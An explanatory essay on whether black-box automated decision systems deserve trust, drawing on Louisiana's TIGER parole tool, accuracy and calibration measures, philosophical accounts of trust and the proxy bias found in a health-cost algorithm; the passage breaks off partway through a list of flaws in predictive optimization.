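# Trust in black-box automated systems for high-stakes ethical decisions

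## Black-box decision systems and the argument for using them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that the decision is based on. Courts, parole boards, hospitals, employers, banks and welfare offices use such systems. Some are little more than checklists, while others are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting very many numerical weights. Many are black boxes, meaning that neither the people who use them nor the people whose cases they process can see how the input leads to the output. It is hardest to say whether such a system deserves trust when the decision depends partly on human judgement, for instance of someone's excuses, character or capacity to change. Parole is one such decision, and Louisiana has recently given software an unusually large part in it.

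### From a prisoner's file to a cancelled hearing

In the summer of 2024, Calvin Alexander was preparing for a September hearing before the Louisiana parole board. He was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible. *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, opens with his story.

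The data behind that letter came from Alexander's past. Louisiana's corrections department scores prisoners with TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a tool it developed with researchers at Louisiana State University to estimate who will reoffend after release. The inputs ProPublica lists include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier revocations of parole. TIGER rated Alexander a moderate risk. A history of parole violations weighs heavily in the score, and he had once violated his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. The score did not include his anger management classes, his drug treatment or the trade he had learned in prison.

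The legislature set the threshold. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions a prisoner must meet for parole from 1 August 2024: no major disciplinary offence in the previous 36 months, 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, substance abuse treatment where applicable, a course or certificate in literacy, education or job skills, and a low-risk designation from a validated instrument. A low rating is necessary but not sufficient, since the prisoner must also meet the other conditions and then win a unanimous vote, so ProPublica overstates the score's role in calling it the sole measure of eligibility. A moderate rating rules out parole without a hearing. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings for this reason between August and mid-December 2024. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or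 high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole.

Before the new law, TIGER was decision support, and the board could give its score whatever weight it liked. In 2021 Alonzo Allen came before the board with the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. His warden praised his work against addiction, one member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, driving a truck and keeping to the terms of his parole. His success does not prove the score was wrong, because many people rated moderate risk never reoffend. By the time Alexander's turn came, the legislature had changed the effect of a moderate score.

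A decision is solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement, meaning no review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Alexander's exclusion fits that description, since the board no longer had the authority to hear him. Other cases are harder to classify. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who uses a computer's credit assessment to decide on a loan. The employee officially makes the decision, but may lack the time or skill to do more than approve the recommendation, or may follow it to avoid blame. Many of the risks are then the same as under full automation, even where the law treats the two differently.

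General language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have made it easier to move from using software to inform a decision to letting it make the decision. This is because a single model can summarise a file, score it against a list of criteria and recommend an outcome, even if nobody built it for that job. Organisations do not always notice when this change has happened. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded after engaging with more than 30 employers that most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions.

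### Why people cannot see inside

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity. An owner may withhold details of the system, often as a trade secret. The people affected may lack the expertise to read code or statistics. Or the model may be so complex that even its developers, with full access to it, cannot follow how it reached a particular result.

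When people cannot understand a system because its workings are secret, disclosure can solve the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used public records requests to get the material for its audit of TIGER. *TIGER Algorithmic Audit* describes several models, some for risk and some for the programmes a prisoner may need. Lack of expertise is harder to overcome. Alexander, a prisoner who left school in the fourth grade and cannot read or write, said in answers dictated to a fellow prisoner that prisoners had "no idea of how they come up with these scores". Publishing the formula would do little for him directly, although a lawyer or a statistician could use it on his behalf.

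Disclosure may not be enough when a model is very complex. The owner of a large neural network could publish every weight and still give the reader no checkable reason for a decision. TIGER is probably not complex in this sense. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a university article on the tool, says that TIGER's developers were using logistic regression for the newer models. This method multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so anyone who had the weights could redo the calculation on paper. It therefore seems that Louisiana could disclose most of how TIGER works if it chose, and the argument that a powerful model has to be opaque would not justify keeping it secret.

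### Reading a scan and deciding on parole

A decision is high-stakes when its effects on someone are serious or hard to reverse. It is also an ethical decision, in the sense that matters for what follows, when it rests on contestable values or on a judgement of a person. Reading a medical scan is high-stakes but hardly ethical in this sense. The tumour is there or it isn't, whatever anyone thinks of the patient, and a biopsy can show afterwards whether the reading was right. (What to do about the tumour may be another matter.)

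Parole raises a question that seems similar, whether the prisoner will reoffend, and TIGER's risk models address it. But the parole committee's rules, which Justia (2024) reproduces, direct it to consider the risk score alongside the prisoner's plans for work and housing and his participation in education and treatment. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) likewise describes careful, individualised reviews informed by risk assessment, but a prisoner with a moderate score now gets no such review.

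Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) describes a case from August 2025 that shows what the review involves. Ray Soileau was nearing the end of a 14-year sentence for punching his mother in the eye and then fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and is in poor health, begged the board to send him home to help her. An assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him vouched for him. Four of the five board members voted for release. The fifth considered him a danger to his family, and under the unanimity rule her vote kept him in prison. All five had heard the same testimony. They may have disagreed in their predictions about another assault, but they also had to decide how much the victim's wishes should count when she would bear the risk, and no later test will show who was right about that.

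### What "accurate" means

Suppose a state releases 100 prisoners and 40 of them later return to prison, close to the 42% five-year return rate that LSU gave for Louisiana in 2021. A risk tool had flagged 40 of the 100 before their release. The split below is invented, but it produces an accuracy of 80%, the minimum LSU claims for TIGER.

| | Returned to prison | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
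| Flagged as a risk | 30 | 10 (false positives) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that the tool classified correctly, here 80 out of 100 (30 people it flagged who returned and 50 it did not flag who stayed out). A false positive is a person whom the tool flagged but who did not return. The tool flagged 10 of the 60 people who stayed out, a false positive rate of about 17%. A false negative is a person who returned without having been flagged. This happened with 10 of the 40 people who returned, or 25%. For a prisoner who has been flagged, the most relevant number is probably the share of flagged people who would have stayed out, which is 10 out of 40, or one in four.

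Two equally accurate tools can make very different errors. In a group of 100 people, 40 of whom returned, a cautious tool that flagged only 20 people, all of whom returned, would miss the other 20 and be 80% accurate. A sweeping tool that flagged all 40 who returned and 20 who did not would also be 80% accurate. If a flag means no parole, the sweeping tool would keep 20 people in prison by mistake, while the cautious tool would keep none.

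The base rate is the share of all cases that have the outcome, 40% in the table. It determines how accurate a tool must be to do better than predicting the same outcome for every case. With a return rate of 42%, someone who predicted that nobody would come back would be right 58% of the time. LSU puts the accuracy of the state's previous tool, a 13-question form, at 62%, barely better than that guess. An accuracy of 80% is a substantial gain over 58%.

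The base rate also affects how many flags are wrong. If the tool has the error rates from the table and is applied to 1,000 people of whom only 100 will return, it flags 75 of those 100 and 150 of the other 900, so two in three flags are false alarms. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said that in 15 years of Louisiana release data, nobody convicted of second-degree murder had come back to prison. Any flag in a group like that would have been a false positive.

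Most tools produce a range of scores, and researchers commonly summarise how well the scores rank people by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. In 1,500 of them (30 × 50), only the person who returned had a flag. Another 800 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (1,500 + 400) / 2,400, or about 0.79. Tools in the field reach similar values. Duwe, in *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool*, tested an instrument for Minnesota's prisoners and found AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for men and 0.73 to 0.81 for women.

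A tool can rank people well and still give inaccurate risk estimates. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. If someone halved every score in a well-calibrated tool, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but about 30% of the people with a stated risk of 15% would have the outcome. Duwe also reports relatively high calibration for the Minnesota tool. But calibration describes groups, and experts told ProPublica that a tool may correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40.

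None of these measures determines where to set the threshold. A lower threshold means fewer false negatives but more false positives, so somebody has to decide how many people who would have stayed out of trouble the state may hold to prevent one return. False negatives are also easier to see, because everyone can see a parolee's new crime, but a prisoner who was never released cannot show that he would have behaved.

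### The argument for deployment

Suppose, then, that a system is fast and accurate by these measures. The step from there to handing it the decision needs several further premises. Written out, with "decision subject" for the person about whom the decision is made, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system measures what the decision is about.
2. Acting on better predictions leaves people better off.
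3. The decision loses nothing that it needs when no person judges the case.
4. Nobody owes decision subjects reasons that the system cannot give.
5. Human supervisors will catch the remaining errors.

Therefore, people should trust the system with the decision.

A high AUC supports at most the first two premises. It supports premise 1 only if the system predicts the outcome that the decision should depend on, and premise 2 only if people act sensibly on the scores. Premises 3 and 4 would be just as open to dispute if the predictions were perfect. The conclusion is also that people should trust the system, which may involve more than relying on its good track record.

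Still, the argument has considerable merit, largely because the human judgment that the software replaces is flawed. A Louisiana corrections official told LSU that before TIGER, parole officers had nothing to go on except their experience "and the biases that came along with that". Parole boards are inconsistent too. ProPublica found that two members of the current Louisiana board have voted for release in only about 21% of their cases, while its chair has done so at nearly twice that rate. Since the board assigns members to cases at random, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain much of that gap, and a prisoner's chances depend partly on which members hear the case. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same file every time. Research on bail judges has raised similar doubts about unaided human prediction.

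Better prediction can also help people get out of prison. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who developed TIGER with Nordyke, says the old form rated the vast majority of prisoners medium risk, so almost nobody got out. TIGER placed most of them on the low-risk side. Andrew Hundley, sentenced at 15 to life without parole, left prison in 2016 after 19 years, helped by a low score the researchers had calculated for his hearing. He went on to earn a degree and run an organisation for newly released prisoners.

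The claims about speed and cost are weaker, at least in Louisiana. State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the 2024 bill, argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release and that a cut-off would make the system more efficient. But the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. LSU says its work helped save the state more than $150 million a year, based on 9,000 fewer prisoners at $17,742 each. However, a 2017 law widened parole eligibility at about the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate. The savings also depend on the rule for using the score. In May 2026, ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* reported that the number of state prisoners grew by about 8% in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry, who signed the bill, took office.

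Removing the software would not have restored the old odds of parole either. In Landry's first two years, the board held 714 hearings and freed 185 people, compared with 1,785 hearings and 858 releases in the previous two years. At the earlier rate, it would have freed about 343 of the 714. This drop in the grant rate occurred at the hearings, among people who had already met whatever score requirement then applied. Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and the law now requires them to be unanimous. The board's executive director points out that violent and sexual offenders make up a larger share of the prison population than they used to, so differences in the cases may explain some of the drop.

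## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The argument for deployment concludes that people should trust a system, but its premises are mostly about how well the system performs. Whether good performance is enough to justify trust depends on what trust is. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as it has before. Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves something more, but they disagree about what. It helps to apply their answers to three examples: a clock that keeps good time, an official in a benefits office who decides claims correctly and promptly but doesn't care what happens to the claimants, and an accurate scoring system like TIGER (supposing, for now, that TIGER is as accurate as its developers claim).

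### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier noticed that people can keep relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. Someone who learns that a poisoner has tampered with food at the local shop may have to keep buying there. She can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, or on a poisoner's fear of the new security guards, but she is no longer confident that the people around her mean her no harm. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and it makes people vulnerable to the limits of that good will. Trust and mere reliance differ in how people may reasonably react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

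On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Claimants can therefore only rely on an official who is indifferent to them, since whatever keeps him accurate, perhaps habit or fear of an audit, has nothing to do with them. They can also at most rely on a scoring system, which has no will of any kind and, like a clock, cannot betray anyone.

This seems rather strict for public offices. Few people expect a tax inspector to wish them well, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody can trust one. Karen Jones's account in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* deals with this better. A person is trustworthy towards someone, in some area, if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Friendship or conscientiousness can make her respond this way, but fear cannot, because a frightened person carefully tracks what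 others expect but has no reason to deliver once the threat of punishment is gone. Jones thinks self-interest fails for a similar reason, and takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds until the officer's posting ends and the merchant refuses to return the money.

On this account, an official can be emotionally detached and still be trustworthy. Jones imagines someone distributing famine relief who ignores, as her role requires, that one of the applicants is her own daughter. Strangers can trust her because she shuts out what would normally move her. The indifferent official is untrustworthy because he doesn't treat the claimants' dependence on him as a reason to get their claims right, and he might stop trying if the audits stopped. A scoring system such as TIGER also fails, because its formula applies the same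 weights whether or not a prisoner's freedom depends on the result. A language model is a harder case because it can process a plea as text, and its output may change as a result. It is unclear whether this amounts to treating someone's dependence as a reason, and philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind.

All three cases would count as trustworthy on a much less demanding view. Diego Gambetta, whom Jones quotes, defines trust as the probability that one agent assigns to another's doing something that affects him, and calls someone trustworthy when that probability is high enough to make cooperation worth considering. Gambetta was writing about people and groups, but his definition can easily be extended to machines. Jones objects that grouping the fearful, the vain and the virtuous together explains nothing and gives no guidance on how to make people more trustworthy. This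 is a good objection to a theory of human relationships, but it has less force against someone who only wants to know whether a score is right.

Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not appeal to motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment by the trusted party. In her example, a colleague reliably brings too much lunch to work. Someone who depends on the leftovers is relying on him, and has no complaint if one day there are none. But suppose the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch in advance. To the extent that he has then committed himself, it is reasonable to "feel betrayed and expect apologies" (Hawley, quoted in the encyclopedia) if he brings nothing.

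On Hawley's account, by contrast, claimants can trust the official whatever he feels, because he took on a commitment to decide claims properly when he accepted the job. They can also resent it if he neglects their files. The clock and the scoring system have made no commitments, but the organisations around the system have. LSU has told the public that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, and Louisiana has promised in law to provide a validated instrument. If the validation proved worthless, a prisoner could reasonably say that someone responsible for the system had let him down.

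Onora O'Neill was more interested in what people should do about trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argued that people should aim to place trust well rather than to trust more, since trust in the wrong people does harm. Placing trust well includes refusing it to those who don't deserve it. She looks for competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand, and expects anyone who wants to be trusted to provide evidence that others can use to judge. One can check a clock against another clock. The official may meet this standard too, if he is honest about what he does and claimants can see his record. With a scoring system, the demand for honesty applies to whoever describes it. "80% accurate" may be true and still mislead people who don't know the base rate. Calvin Alexander had no usable evidence about whether TIGER deserved his trust, so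 he could not have placed it well even if it did.

These accounts do not reduce to one, but at least Jones's and Hawley's both fit a description of trust as reliance plus an expectation that the trusted party will respond to one's dependence or keep a commitment. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trusting someone or something, whether or not anyone does.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

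Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, the trusted party must be capable of feeling something towards the person who trusts. On normative accounts, others must be able to hold the trusted party responsible. AI systems meet neither condition. They do satisfy the rational account, on which trust is a calculated expectation about behaviour, but Ryan thought this account describes reliance rather than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, though it notes some disagreement.

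Ryan also worried that when an agency calls its software trustworthy, it draws attention away from the people who built the software and chose to use it, who are the only ones who can answer for the results. On this view, trust belongs with developers, deployers and institutions. A prisoner in Louisiana who feels betrayed can blame the legislators who set the cut-off and the department that runs the tool.

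Moving the trust to an institution does not remove the question about the machine. Suppose a prisoner trusts the corrections department to use only sound tools. If the tool is a complex model, the department's staff cannot see inside it either, so their assurance is only as good as its test results. Trust is also harder to apply to institutions than to people. Hawley (2017), in *Trustworthy groups and organisations*, argued that the distinction between trustworthiness and mere reliability matters less for collectives than for individuals. If she was right, trusting a dependable department may not be so different from relying on a dependable formula. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, disputes her scepticism. Whichever view is right, a department differs from a formula in that it can apologise, pay compensation and replace the tool.

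Juan Durán and Nico Formanek start from the opposite end. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018) they defended computational reliabilism, a view they developed for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. Durán and Formanek named four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable:

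- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what it should and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge of the subject and of how to build such models.

None of this requires anyone to know how the system works internally. People often rely on things they don't understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Ryan could accept all of this and call the result justified reliance rather than trust, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

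The more serious reply is that the evidence at best supports believing an output, for example that 40% of people with a certain score return to prison. It does not follow that the state should hold a particular person with that score. Validation also needs a right answer to compare the output with, and the dispute at Ray Soileau's parole hearing had none. Finally, a record of success applies only to the conditions in which the tool was used, so a tool that has worked well as one consideration among several has no record yet as an automatic bar to parole. Computational reliabilism is therefore at its strongest for predictions that people can check, made under the same conditions in which the tool was tested.

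### The official, the decision subject and the public

Whether trust is well placed also depends on who is trusting, and with what. Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something she values. An official trusts a scoring system with the quality of her work over many cases. The decision subject has only his own case at stake. The public has an interest in safety, cost and equal treatment across all cases.

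An official who has seen the test results of the hypothetical risk tool from the previous section may have good grounds to rely on it for sorting files, though that doesn't mean she would notice its mistakes. But a prisoner whom the tool wrongly flags suffers all the harm of that error, however well the tool performs on average.

The people who use an automated system, the people it assesses and the public may not all have good reason to trust it. A claimant may have good reason to trust a benefits office that reopens any refusal on request, even if the clerk has seen no evidence that the office's newly bought score works on local claimants. Published audits might show the public that a bank's system treats groups of applicants evenly, but they don't help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts. A score that approves nearly everyone may suit loan officers and borrowers but leave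 taxpayers to cover the defaults.

Decision subjects usually have no say in whether to depend on the system, but that does not by itself rule out trust. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, states that trust need not begin with a voluntary act. But Jones points out that people sometimes have to count on an outcome they seriously doubt, so a prisoner's submission to a score does not show whether he trusts it. Most citizens will never depend on a parole score. Joshua Kelsall argues that trust does not require reliance. On his account, to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if one relied on them, which fits the public's position rather well.

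*Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) defines institutional trust as citizens' belief that institutions act as the public expects. The researchers simulated an aid organisation that distributes goods such as solar panels or cook stoves. Simulated residents lost trust when they received poor service or saw their neighbours treated unequally, and could then refuse further help. The more weight the organisation gave to saving resources, the better it did by its own measure and the more trust it lost. Because the researchers wrote the rules by which residents gained and lost trust, this is not evidence about real citizens, but it does show how a system can meet its owner's goals while giving the people it serves less reason to cooperate.

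### What moves people's trust

Experiments give a mixed picture of what people want from automated decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each participant read about one kind of decision and rated how acceptable it would be for human employees, and for an automated system, to make the assessment behind it. Participants then chose between versions of the system with different weaknesses, and some participants had to trade accuracy against fairness.

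| Decision | Found human assessment acceptable | Found automated assessment acceptable | Put accuracy before fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Insurance premium | 49% | 48% | 78% |

People preferred human assessment in every case except insurance, where the difference was not significant. Many wrote that a person can look beyond the data and recognise that someone has changed. The low figures for prison are harder to interpret because a company determined the sentence in that scenario, which people may have disliked whether a human or an automated system did the assessing.

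The last column suggests broad tolerance of bias, but only for a deliberately neutral example, a system that favoured brunettes. At one extreme, the system strongly favoured them and was otherwise correct, and at the other it favoured nobody and was highly inaccurate. People who accept an unfair advantage for brunettes may not accept one for white applicants. In the prison scenario, members of minority groups found the automated system less acceptable than other participants did. This result was marginal (p = 0.045), was one of many comparisons, and did not appear in the other scenarios.

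In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to choose a system as an organisation would, rather than as people the system would judge. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and completely opaque. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one use: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system were about 1.9 times as high for the eye disease as for hiring or credit, and about 1.7 times as high as for the offenders. This fits the distinction between reading a scan and deciding on parole, but the effect was small. The use, the wording and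 whether participants expected to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

Half the participants read about each system's accuracy rate and half about its error rate ("95% accurate" or "5% errors"). The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose. But people who had read about accuracy reported more trust in their chosen system, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and rated it as more competent. People who were generally more ready to trust AI systems also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.48), which suggests that trust scores depend partly on the person giving them.

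*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) examines "trust junk", material that raises trust in a model without helping anyone assess it. The study used a deliberately crude model built from the records of 20,000 candidates for the American bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates passed, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%).

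The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates alongside the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates with their actual exam results. The information was all correct but didn't reveal how the model worked.

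The group with the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, against 75.3%. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least material. The effect on judgements of fairness was weaker. Participants who saw more material rated the model as fairer on race, but answers about gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Each group had fewer than 30 people and the model was deliberately extreme, so the exact figures may not apply to real systems.

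Still, every group saw the same model, so the difference in trust cannot have come from the model. The same is true of the two descriptions of accuracy in the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues. If trust can rise while the system stays the same, a high trust rating is not evidence that the system is trustworthy. A low rating is not evidence that it is untrustworthy either, since people may distrust a sound system because of its owner or because they dislike computers. O'Neill made a related point about opinion polls, that people often keep depending on institutions they say they distrust.

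Ratings could be informative if raters had evidence that varied with the system's quality. In the bar exam study, a simple chart of how much each input mattered would have shown that the model used only race and gender. Correll and colleagues deliberately left the chart out, and no participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

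## What a system measures and what the decision asks

Trust ratings reveal so little about a system that the system itself has to be examined. The argument for deployment starts from the premise that the system measures what the decision is about. This premise can be false even when the system scores very high on accuracy, because developers can only test a model against recorded outcomes.

### How a proxy enters

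To train a model, a developer needs many past cases with known outcomes. A parole board wants to know who will commit crimes, but no database records every crime. Databases do record arrests, convictions and returns to prison, so the developer chooses one of these as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing the decision is about. Every figure for accuracy, AUC or calibration then describes how well the model predicts the proxy.

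Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, traced such substitutions in eight widely used systems, five of which appear below.

| System | What the decision is about | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (release before trial) | Risk of crime or of missing court | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Maltreatment of a child | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years |
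| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | A measure that varies by job, such as sales or client ratings |
| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Impact Pro (health care) | Medical risk | Health care costs |

Random errors in a proxy make a model less accurate, but errors that are more common for some people than for others also make it unfair, and the usual tests won't reveal this. Police find drug offences mainly where they look for them, so two people who are equally likely to offend may not be equally likely to be arrested. The same problem affects arrests for violent crime, which some researchers prefer to use because they consider them less dependent on police discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) shows that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varies with the circumstances of the offence and the offender's race.

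The size of the distortion is hard to measure because nobody has the true crime figures to compare with the arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data differs by 12% to 19%, depending on the method, between Black and white people who are otherwise similar. The comparison can account only for characteristics that the data record. The paper treats the difference as a strong indication of bias in arrests, though not as proof.

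Return to prison, the outcome behind the Louisiana figures given earlier, is also a problematic measure because parole officers can send people back for breaking a release condition, such as a curfew, without any new crime. A model that predicts returns may partly be predicting how strictly officers supervise people.

Sometimes the proxy is missing for people the decision concerns. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well an applicant performs only if it hires them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart attack prediction, describes how such selection can make an outcome look more predictable than it is. The test results then hold for people the old process selected, but not necessarily for all applicants.

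### Cost in place of medical need

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unusually, the researchers could see the inputs, the scores, the outcome the developers had trained the model to predict, and the patients' later health.

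The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme, and the system referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

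The model was fair when judged by costs. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and they were also close among patients with the highest scores. When the researchers compared health instead, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because the number of diagnoses depends on how often people see a doctor.

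The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted costs correctly was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Possible reasons given in the study for the lower spending include problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

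To estimate the effect of this, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, doctors had the final say over many enrolments but corrected only a small part of the gap.

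The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

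Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. The group's share of all spending falls by about a quarter, while its share of all chronic illness rises by about 40%. Which model is better depends on the programme's purpose, which no measure of accuracy can determine. Predicting costs had some justification, since saving money was one of the programme's aims.

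The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers predicted an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The researchers reported this as an experiment and hoped that a future version of the product would include the improvement.

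New York's insurance and health regulators reacted quickly. In October 2019, they identified the product as UnitedHealth's Impact Pro and told the company to stop using it unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. UnitedHealth replied that the study had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost", according to Government Technology. The model did predict cost well, but this caused the problem because cost was being used as a measure of medical need.

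A federal rule of April 2024 went further by banning discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the ban takes effect on 1 May 2025. The rule also requires health providers to look for tools that use protected characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* argues that this duty should extend to all tools, since bias can arise without any such input. The cost model, for example, left out race and was still biased by race, and the duty would reach it only because it happened to use age and sex.

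Researchers have developed ways to catch the problem earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers check whether the outcome they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible outcomes before anyone builds the full model, and tests it on 1,024 patients from the health cost case. Such methods can only compare outcomes that somebody has recorded. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to replace cost with a measure closer to illness because hospitals record blood pressure and blood sugar.

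### The case against predictive optimization

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix biased labels. Wang and colleagues drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about predictive optimization, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college uses predictive optimization if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

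The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose the eight they considered most consequential. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a newsletter article about the project, they explain that they also read more than 100 papers on the weaknesses of such systems. From these they drew seven flaws:

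1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a student is likely to drop out does not tell a college what would help her stay.
2. The model predicts a proxy, as in the cases above.
3. The people it judges differ from those it learned from. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions.
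4. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
5. Groups fare differently, and no technical adjustment removes the conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated tool cannot in general give both the same rate of false positives.
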